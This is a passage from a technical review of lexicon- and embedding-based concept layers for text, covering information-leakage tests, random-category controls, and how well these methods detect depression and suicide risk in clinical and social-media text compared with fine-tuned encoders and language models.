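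*On the Learnability of Concepts* (2020) kept LIWC's word lists but replaced the word vectors with random ones. A linear classifier trained on half of a list recognized the other half no better than chance. The lists select the words, but any similarity between those words comes from the vectors, so what a SenteCon centroid measures depends on the encoder as well as the list.

### A leakage test that needs true concept labels

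Random concepts show how much accuracy a layer can reach without meaningful names. A complementary test measures information leakage in properly named concepts. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the outcome, based on the concepts' true values. They then train two linear classifiers on the least correlated concept, one with its true values and one with the model's scores. They repeat this with the two least correlated concepts, then three, and so on until they use all *k*.

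If the true values of weakly related concepts barely predict the outcome but the model's scores predict it well, the scores must contain something extra. The measure averages the positive gaps between the two classifiers:

LEAK = Σ max(F1 from scores − F1 from true values, 0) / Σ (1 − F1 from true values)

Both sums run over the *k* steps. The result is 0 if the scores never predict the outcome better than the true values do, and 1 if they always predict it perfectly.

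Debole and colleagues used three image tasks: finding a red pill shape among computer-generated objects, predicting the recorded gender of celebrities, and identifying birds. Each cell shows the model's F1 on the outcome, followed by its leakage.

| Source of the concept scores | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human labels | 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.10 |
| Cosine similarity to phrases | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.01 |
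| A layer trained to reproduce similarities | 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.01 |
| Training on labels from an object detector | 0.52 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.02 |
| Training on answers from a vision-language model | 0.54 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.02 |

The cosine method is the closest to SenteCon, and its leakage ranges from 0.01 to 0.81 depending on the task. Human labels reduced leakage on shapes but did not prevent it on faces. All the models predicted gender almost equally well even though their leakage ranged from 0.41 to 0.99, so accuracy on the outcome is a poor indicator of leakage.

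The low values for birds may be due more to the labels than to the models. In the version of the bird data that most studies use, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, and no two species share the same set. The true labels therefore identify the species perfectly, so no model's scores can identify it more accurately.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these labels with annotations of what is visible in each photograph. The two agreed in only about 82% of cases. Classifiers trained on the photograph-level annotations identified at most 37.5% of the birds, while concept models often exceed 70%. By that standard, much of the concept models' accuracy comes from information about the species that their concepts don't capture, though some of the difference may come from annotation errors or from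 details that yes/no labels miss.

Low leakage can also mean that a model doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the concepts-task leakage score of Parisini and colleagues to four kinds of model. The lowest value, 0.0017, was for a model that predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts. SenteCon can't bypass its categories this way.

Debole and colleagues' test would be hard to run on text because, like other leakage measures, it needs far more ratings than the 100 MELD lines provide.

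Removing evidence from the input takes less annotation. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to and measured how much the concept's score fell. In one widely used type of concept model, scores fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. In text, one could delete the words that express anger and check whether the anger score falls more than when the same number of other words are deleted.

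### A proposed test for lexicon-based layers

A proposed test for SenteCon would change only the categories and keep the texts, encoder and type of head the same. Researchers would run three substitutions on both a pre-trained and a fine-tuned encoder.

Researchers could create random categories by shuffling the category assignments in the lexicon, so that each word takes on all the categories of another word. If "cried" took the place of "salary", for example, it would move to work and money. Every category would keep its size, and sadness would still be part of negative emotion, but the words in a category would no longer share a meaning.

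Replacing categories with random ones needs care because averages of many random words are nearly the same. The typical distance between such an average and the average of the whole lexicon shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of words. For a random category of 74 words, the size of LIWC's death category, the distance is about a ninth of that for a single word. For 1,393 words, the size of LIWC's overall affect category, it is about a 37th.

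The random categories would therefore have very similar scores, and a penalty on large weights could keep the head from using the small differences. Real categories might then perform better for reasons unrelated to meaning. Researchers could reduce this advantage by subtracting the lexicon-wide average from every centroid, real or random, standardizing the scores, and tuning the penalty separately for each version.

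Shuffling the category names can't change accuracy, but it would test how well the scores agree with readers' ratings. If they agreed as well under random names as under the real ones, the names would not describe the texts. Researchers could also compare each line's scores with a different line's ratings to measure how much of the agreement doesn't depend on the text. Lin and Morency's published ratings would be enough for both checks.

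The third substitution applies the same random rotation to all the centroids in the embedding space. This preserves the angles between categories, but the centroids no longer correspond to any words. The rotation in the depression study only mixed the existing scores, and doing the same in SenteCon would leave the span of the centroids unchanged.

The extra computation would be small. Fine-tuning doesn't use the lexicon, so every version could use the same fine-tuned encoder, and each new set of categories would need only new centroids and a new head. Yeh and colleagues averaged 30 random draws, which would be a reasonable number here too. More draws would not make up for a small test set, so researchers should also compare the versions' predictions text by text.

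The results could be summarized as the share of the layer's gain over guessing that depends on the real categories:

share = (accuracy with real categories − accuracy with random ones) / (accuracy with real categories − accuracy of guessing)

In Wang and Paschke's experiments, the corresponding share is about 2% for CIFAR-10 and 20% for bird species. The main possible outcomes for text are:

| Result | Meaning |
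|---|---|
| Real categories beat both random words and rotated centroids | The lexicon's grouping of words helps prediction |
| Real categories and random words tie, and both beat rotated centroids | Averages of word embeddings are useful, but the lexicon's grouping adds nothing |
| All three tie | Accuracy gives no evidence that the categories matter |

If fine-tuning the encoder has already arranged the texts by label, a three-way tie is the most likely result. If the real categories still did clearly better, that arrangement would not fully explain SenteCon's near-tie with the black box.

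If real categories clearly outperform scrambled or random ones with a pre-trained encoder, that would support the claim that the lexicon contributes to prediction. It would not show that every category helps, since on film reviews the whole advantage might come from positive and negative emotion. Replacing one group of related categories at a time would help show which groups matter. Replacing a single category would be less informative because a closely related one could provide similar information, as negative emotion might for sadness.

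If real and random categories gave equal accuracy on top of a pre-trained encoder, the real categories' scores could still match readers' judgments. A psychologist could then use them to describe how much anger or sadness a set of interviews contains. But the head's weights would not be good evidence that anger or sadness drives the predictions.

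## Studies of psychological and clinical text

Lin and Morency recommend pre-trained SenteCon+ for healthcare and psychology, but they tested it on film reviews, opinion videos and sitcom dialogue. Psychologists have tested methods closely related to SenteCon on crisis conversations, patients' accounts of their problems and answers to questions about mood. Like SenteCon, these methods score a text by its similarity to a named concept, but they represent the concept with questionnaire items or expert-chosen phrases as well as single words.

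### Questionnaire items in place of words

Contextualized construct representation (CCR), which Atari and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes its concepts from established questionnaires. In *From prediction to measurement*, Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues applied CCR to depression using the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory. An encoder embeds statements from the inventory, such as "I am so sad and unhappy that I can't stand it". A text's depression score is its cosine similarity to the centroid of these embeddings. SenteCon also scores texts by similarity to a centroid, but CCR computes the centroid from statements that psychologists have already validated.

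Questionnaire items share a style as well as a subject, so a text can score high partly because it reads like a questionnaire. Teitelbaum and Simchon, in *Neural text embeddings in psychological research* (2025), proposed a remedy for this "questionnaire-ness", which Plank and colleagues also tested. It subtracts one centroid from another:

anchored vector = average of items that express a symptom − average of items that express its absence

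Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional embedding reflects low mood and the second reflects questionnaire style. Items about feeling sad average (0.6, 0.8), and items about not feeling sad average (−0.6, 0.8). A gloomy social media post at (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the sad average, but a neutral statement in questionnaire style at (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.8. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the shared style and gives the anchored vector (1.2, 0). The post has a similarity of 1 to this vector, and the neutral statement has a similarity of 0.

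SenteCon's centroids may have a similar problem, since they include whatever isolated words have in common. A linear head can cancel much of this shared component by giving one category a positive weight and another a negative weight, but the component still affects any category score read on its own.

Plank and colleagues compared both versions of CCR with a black-box baseline, a linear regression trained on the embeddings to predict depression scores. The table shows the correlation between each method's output and the writers' own answers to a depression questionnaire.

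| Method | Descriptions of symptoms (500 people) | Reddit posts (80 people) | Outpatients' intake texts (601 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCR | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Anchored CCR | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Regression on the embedding | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

When people described their symptoms directly, a single anchored score with no training came within 0.05 of the black box. The black box had a larger lead on the intake texts, though no method did well on them. These texts were answers to questions about how the patients' problems had developed and what else was causing them stress, so they resembled the questionnaire less. On Reddit the black box did worst, probably because 80 people are too few to train a regression on an embedding with 1,024 numbers.

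Anchoring made a clear difference only for the symptom descriptions. Among the outpatients, plain CCR scores were higher for people with a primary diagnosis of depression (*d* = 0.41), while anchored scores barely differed between groups (*d* = 0.12). Subtracting the opposite items can evidently remove useful information along with style.

Plain CCR scores also vary little. They averaged about 0.8 in all three datasets, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. Nearly all of each score is therefore common to every text, so a raw score of 0.8 does not indicate whether the writer is depressed. The common part may come from questionnaire style or from the encoder giving most pairs of texts a high similarity.

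### Moving from one kind of text to another

A regression trained on questionnaire scores can use anything in the text that predicts them, including signs of the writer's gender, education or income. This is the same problem as information leakage in a concept layer. Plank and colleagues compare such a regression to a depression questionnaire that includes gender as an item because women have higher rates of depression. The extra item might improve prediction, but the total score would no longer measure only depression.

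They tested each trained regression on the other two datasets. The regression trained on symptom descriptions correlated with depression at 0.37 on Reddit and 0.19 on the intake texts, about as well as CCR. The one trained on intake texts reached 0.34 on the symptom descriptions, compared with 0.69 for a regression trained on such descriptions. The one trained on Reddit reached 0.44 on the symptom descriptions and 0.07 on the intake texts.

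People may express depression differently in different settings, so poor transfer doesn't prove that a model has learned the wrong thing. A second, more direct check compared directions learned by a related regression method with the anchored questionnaire vector. The direction learned from the symptom descriptions had a cosine similarity of 0.66 to that vector, while unrelated directions in 1,024 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.06 of zero. The labels and the questionnaire therefore led to much the same concept when people wrote about their symptoms, but the directions learned from the other two datasets had little in common with the questionnaire vector.

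Teitelbaum and Simchon argue that the encoder can itself make transfer harder. Plain word vectors may generalize better across genres than contextual embeddings when the score is a cosine similarity or a dot product, even though reflecting context is an obvious advantage. This is probably because an encoder's embedding also reflects format, tone and sentence structure, all of which affect cosine similarity. An average of plain word vectors contains no information about word order, so fewer features of genre can affect the score.

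For abstract qualities that concern the overall feel of a text, especially across several genres, they recommend representing a word list by the average of its word vectors, as in *Dictionaries and distributions*. They recommend CCR when the texts resemble the questionnaire, as when participants answer a related prompt, and training on labelled examples only when the examples are numerous and reliable.

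The warning about genre applies equally to SenteCon. If clinical notes get higher sadness scores than tweets, the difference may come from the genre. The problem is smaller within one genre, because the texts are similar in style.

### A scale between two poles

Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, use the same subtraction to build a scale. One end might be "happy" and the other "sad". If *a* is the average embedding of the anchors at one end minus the average at the other, a text with embedding *x* scores

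score = (*x* · *a*) / ‖*a*‖

Luongo and colleagues built some scales from single words and others from questionnaire items, using the same pre-trained encoder for both. A text's score on a scale is its position along the line between the scale's two ends.

They applied the scales to existing data from 145 people, most of whom took part twice, two weeks apart. Participants were asked whether they had been depressed, and answered by choosing words from a list, writing their own words, writing phrases or writing a paragraph. The table shows correlations with the CES-D, a standard depression questionnaire. The correlations are corrected for measurement error in the CES-D, which makes each figure somewhat higher. The items come from a different questionnaire, the Zung depression scale.

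| Answer | Scale built from words | Scale built from Zung items |
|---|---|---|
| Words chosen from a list | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Own words | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Phrases | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Paragraph, embedded whole | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Paragraph, average of sentence scores | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The two scales perform about equally well on short answers, but the word-based scale barely works on whole paragraphs. When Luongo and colleagues scored the odd and even sentences of each paragraph separately, its estimated reliability was only 0.21. Plain SenteCon may have the same problem, since it also compares whole texts with averages of single words. The problem may be less severe for SenteCon because its averages usually cover many more words and its head combines many categories.

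Scoring sentences separately helped both scales. The improvement can't come from averaging the scores, because the formula is linear in *x*:

average of (*x*ᵢ · *a*) / ‖*a*‖ = (average of *x*ᵢ) · *a* / ‖*a*‖

Averaging the sentence scores gives the same result as scoring the average sentence embedding. The gain must therefore come from running the encoder on one sentence at a time. SenteCon users could try this too without changing the lexicon or the encoder.

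Luongo and colleagues also compared their scales with VADER, a sentiment lexicon that has rules for negation and intensifiers such as "very". The two did about equally well on words and phrases, but on paragraphs the scales' correlations were 0.22 to 0.28 higher. The comparison gives the scales an advantage, because for each result they picked the best of three scales and, for paragraphs, the best of three ways of processing the text, while they tested VADER only one way, on the whole paragraph.

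### The closest phrase in a conversation

In a long conversation, a person may mention suicide once and spend the rest of the time on school or family. A single embedding of the whole conversation could easily dilute that mention. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, describe a method called construct-text similarity, which they present as a more general version of SenteCon. In their main setup, they split the text into clauses, compare every clause with every phrase on an expert-chosen list, and keep the highest similarity:

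score = max over clauses *i* and phrases *j* of cos(clause *i*, phrase *j*)

In one of their invented examples, a person writes about feeling alone, going to therapy and wanting out. The loneliness list contains "lonely", "alone" and "no one talks to me". The text's loneliness score is 0.77, the highest similarity between any of its clauses and any phrase on the list, and it comes from the clause "I've been feeling all alone". The clause about therapy doesn't affect the score. A reader can see which clause and phrase produced the score, which is harder with a centroid.

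Taking the maximum gives longer texts more chances of a high score because they have more clauses, even if none of those clauses is about the concept. A negated clause such as "I'm not suicidal" could also determine the whole score. Low and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not handle negation and hedging well.

### Detecting mental health issues

Low and colleagues compared this method with lexicons and large language models on two collections of text. The first contains conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American counselling service whose counsellors recorded which of 13 issues came up, such as self-harm, grief or bullying. The second contains posts from 11 Reddit communities on similar subjects, and the task was to tell one community's posts from the others'. For each issue or community, they used up to 4,000 texts for training and 600 for testing.

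The measure is ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen text about the issue above a randomly chosen text about something else. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The figures in the table are averaged over the issues and come from a January 2026 manuscript of the study, which *PLOS Digital Health* published in November.

| Model | Training texts | Crisis conversations | Reddit posts |
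|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 100 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| LIWC | 300 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| LIWC | 4,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 100 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 300 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Similarity to one phrase | 0 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Similarity to many phrases | 0 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2B | 0 | 0.61 | not tested |
| Gemma 7B | 0 | 0.82 | not tested |
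| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | not tested | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | not tested | 0.91 |

The Suicide Risk Lexicon lists words and phrases for 49 risk factors, including hopelessness, discrimination and direct self-injury. *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models* (2024) introduced the lexicon, which GPT-4 Turbo drafted and clinical experts then validated. Both lexicons provide word counts to a logistic regression, a linear head for yes/no outcomes.

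With 4,000 training texts, the purpose-built lexicon leads LIWC by 0.04 on the crisis conversations and 0.03 on Reddit, despite having only 50 inputs to LIWC's 117. With 600 test texts, the standard error for a single issue is about 0.015, so a lead of this size averaged over many issues is unlikely to be due to chance. The purpose-built lexicon also needs far fewer labelled texts to reach similar results. With 100 training texts, it does about as well as LIWC with 300, and with 300 it comes within 0.02 of LIWC with 4,000.

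The lexicon also scored a higher AUC than GPT-4o, 0.93 to 0.91, but the comparison was unequal. The lexicon's head was trained on 4,000 labelled posts, so it could learn patterns specific to each community. GPT-4o received only definitions and examples of each issue, and had to judge whether a post clearly mentioned it. A post in a loneliness community that never mentions being lonely would count as an error for GPT-4o. Low and colleagues also replaced unreadable replies, about 3% of the total, with random scores, which could have lowered GPT-4o's AUC by up to 0.03. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

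The table doesn't include a fine-tuned encoder, the natural black-box baseline with 4,000 labelled texts. In the 2024 paper, the Suicide Risk Lexicon predicted risk in crisis conversations about as well as some black-box deep learning models. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the lexicon would lose on these 13 issues.

### Obvious expressions that a model misses

A model can rank most texts correctly and still fail to recognize some of the plainest ways of expressing a concept. Low and colleagues introduced content validity test sets to measure this. In psychology, a test has content validity if it covers the full range of what it is meant to measure. Each test set lists phrases that all the clinicians consulted rated as highly as possible for being typical of the concept, such as "anorexia" for eating disorders. The model classifies each phrase on its own, and its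 score is the percentage it recognizes.

| Model | AUC, crisis conversations | Phrases recognized, crisis models | Phrases recognized, Reddit models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC, 4,000 training texts | 0.82 | 77% | 88% |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon, 4,000 training texts | 0.86 | 99% | 98% |
| Similarity to one phrase | 0.82 | 51% | 43% |
| Similarity to many phrases | 0.82 | 100% | 84% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.61 | 92% | not tested |
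| Gemma 7B | 0.82 | 91% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 94% |

Four models have the same AUC of 0.82 on the crisis conversations, but the share of obvious phrases they recognize ranges from 51% to 100%. More training data doesn't necessarily increase this share. Training on 4,000 conversations instead of 100 raised LIWC's AUC from 0.69 to 0.82, but the share of phrases it recognized fell from 80% to 77%.

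These failures have little effect on AUC because it gives common expressions more weight than rare ones. Suppose an issue has 20 obvious phrases, and two of them appear in 96% of the relevant conversations. A model that recognizes only those two ranks 96% of the relevant conversations perfectly and the other 4% at random. Its AUC is 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98, but it recognizes only 10% of the phrases. Real conversations also contain other clues, so a model can classify one correctly without recognizing its most important phrase. In screening for suicide risk, people who use the rarer phrases may need help just as urgently.

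The new measure also has weaknesses. Its phrases come from the Suicide Risk Lexicon, so a model built on that lexicon is largely tested on its own entries, and Low and colleagues expected it to score near 100%. The test contains only phrases that a model should recognize, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%. Gemma 2B recognized 92% of the phrases but was barely better than guessing on actual conversations.

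The 51% for similarity to one phrase also depends on a cut-off. AUC uses only the order of the scores, but recognizing a phrase requires a minimum score. Low and colleagues note that 0.5 may not be the best cut-off for similarity scores, so a different one might raise the percentage but also produce more false alarms.

### Explaining a prediction of imminent risk

Low and colleagues then used construct-text similarity as a concept layer. They scored conversations on the lexicon's 49 risk factors, added a few counts such as the number of messages, and trained a model to predict whether each one would end in a call to the emergency services. The final model combined many decision trees, so its explanation is less direct than a linear head's. They measured each input's importance by how much using it improved the trees' predictions.

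Lethal means for suicide was the most important feature, followed by substance use and overdose, then the ratio of the texter's words to the counsellor's. Depressed mood and hopelessness mattered much less. A concept layer is attractive because a supervisor at a crisis line can read and question results like these.

However, the study's design makes part of the result almost inevitable. People in the comparison group had suicidal thoughts but no plan, access to means or timeframe, whereas the emergency cases had all three. A model separating the two groups would be expected to rely on mentions of lethal means, so the ranking is weaker evidence of which risk factors matter among suicidal people in general. Low and colleagues also report no black-box baseline for this task, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, the lexicon-based approach loses.

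### Lexicons, encoders and language models on the same tasks

*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Kitchens and colleagues, *Information Systems Research*) includes the fine-tuned encoder that the crisis study lacks. It compares methods for detecting resilience in tweets, empathy in sentences from companies' earnings calls, and positive or negative sentiment in financial news. The table shows AUC for a selection of these methods. Except for the fine-tuned Llama, the language models were given a few examples in the prompt.

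| Method | Resilience | Empathy | Financial news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.716 | 0.671 | 0.716 |
| LSTM trained on the task | 0.871 | 0.806 | 0.903 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.986 | 0.922 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.965 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.934 | 0.861 | over 0.999 |
| GPT-4o | 0.949 | 0.944 | over 0.999 |

The word lists score 0.25 to 0.28 lower than fine-tuned BERT. One list was written for resilience and another for financial language, so a poor match between list and task doesn't explain the gap. The figure for empathy comes from the better of two lists.

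Much of the gap may come from how the word lists were used. Mousavi and colleagues describe lexicon methods as counting or scoring listed terms, with no trained layer to learn how much weight each category should get. In a separate test on health-related text, they added supervised training to LIWC, which then trailed fine-tuned BERT by 0.06 on anxiety, 0.07 on numeracy, 0.13 on health literacy and 0.18 on trust in doctors. The tasks differ, so the smaller gaps can't be attributed entirely to training, but an untrained word count is clearly a poor guide to the accuracy of a lexicon-based model.

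Mousavi and colleagues also tested whether accuracy drops on unusual texts. They sorted the texts into four groups by similarity to the average text and computed AUC within each group. GPT-4o's AUC varied least. On empathy, the standard deviation across groups was 3% of the mean for GPT-4o, 7% for BERT and 27% to 29% for the two word lists. At least one of the figures reported for BERT on resilience must be wrong, because four values that can't exceed 1 can't have a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.09.

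For fairness, they divided the share of positive predictions in one group by the share in another, so that 1 means equal treatment. Across the four health tasks, the average distance from 1 was as follows:

| Method | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC with training | 0.122 | 0.148 |
| LSTM | 0.079 | 0.172 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.086 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4o | 0.048 | 0.090 |

Mousavi and colleagues call LIWC the most biased method, but that is true only for sex, since the LSTM was further from 1 on the bias measure for race. A readable word list evidently does not guarantee equal treatment. The measure also counts every difference between groups as bias, even if one group really does report more anxiety.

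No method in this comparison puts a lexicon-based concept layer on an encoder. SenteCon would probably fall between the word lists and fine-tuned BERT, but these results don't show where.

### When a better word list helps more than a better encoder

A better encoder can recognize new ways of expressing a category, but it can't add a category that the lexicon lacks. LIWC has no category for suicidal thoughts, so in a SenteCon layer built on LIWC, any sign of them can affect the prediction only through scores for categories such as "death" or "sadness". *Using General-purpose Sentiment Lexicons for Suicide Risk Assessment in Electronic Health Records* (2021) reports a similar gap in general sentiment lexicons, which gave no positive or negative value to "overdose", "alcohol" or "plan", though these may be the most important words in the record for a clinician.

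The choice of lexicon also matters when writers have their own vocabulary. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, adapted existing suicide lexicons to the way teenagers type, including abbreviations such as "kms" for "kill myself". They tested the new lexicon on 171,468 messages, searches and other entries, 749 of which human raters had marked as related to suicide.

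The youth lexicon and GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 language model, each found 86% of these entries. But 57% of the lexicon's flags were correct, compared with 36% of GPT-4o mini's, so the lexicon raised roughly 490 false alarms and GPT-4o mini roughly 1,150. Two of the lexicons that Bloom and colleagues started from, both made for other settings, did worse than either.

Even with a well-chosen list, word matches can't establish what a writer means. Among the entries that were truly about suicide, about 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% expressed the writer's own current and apparently sincere suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Adding more slang to the list won't show whether "kms" is a joke or a warning. That depends on context, so a better encoder or language model is more likely to help.

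Redefining the concept can also help a great deal, even with the same encoder. The longer phrase list helped this way on the crisis conversations, and the questionnaire items did on whole paragraphs about depression. Changing the encoder can matter as much, as it did for SenteCon on the dialogue from *Friends*.

A purpose-built lexicon is most likely to help when a general one has no category for the concept, when labelled texts are scarce, or when missing a rare expression would have serious consequences. It would probably add little accuracy with a fine-tuned encoder, because the embedding is already organized around the labels. Nobody appears to have tested this by building one set of SenteCon centroids from LIWC and another from the Suicide Risk Lexicon, then comparing them on the same encoder before and after fine-tuning.
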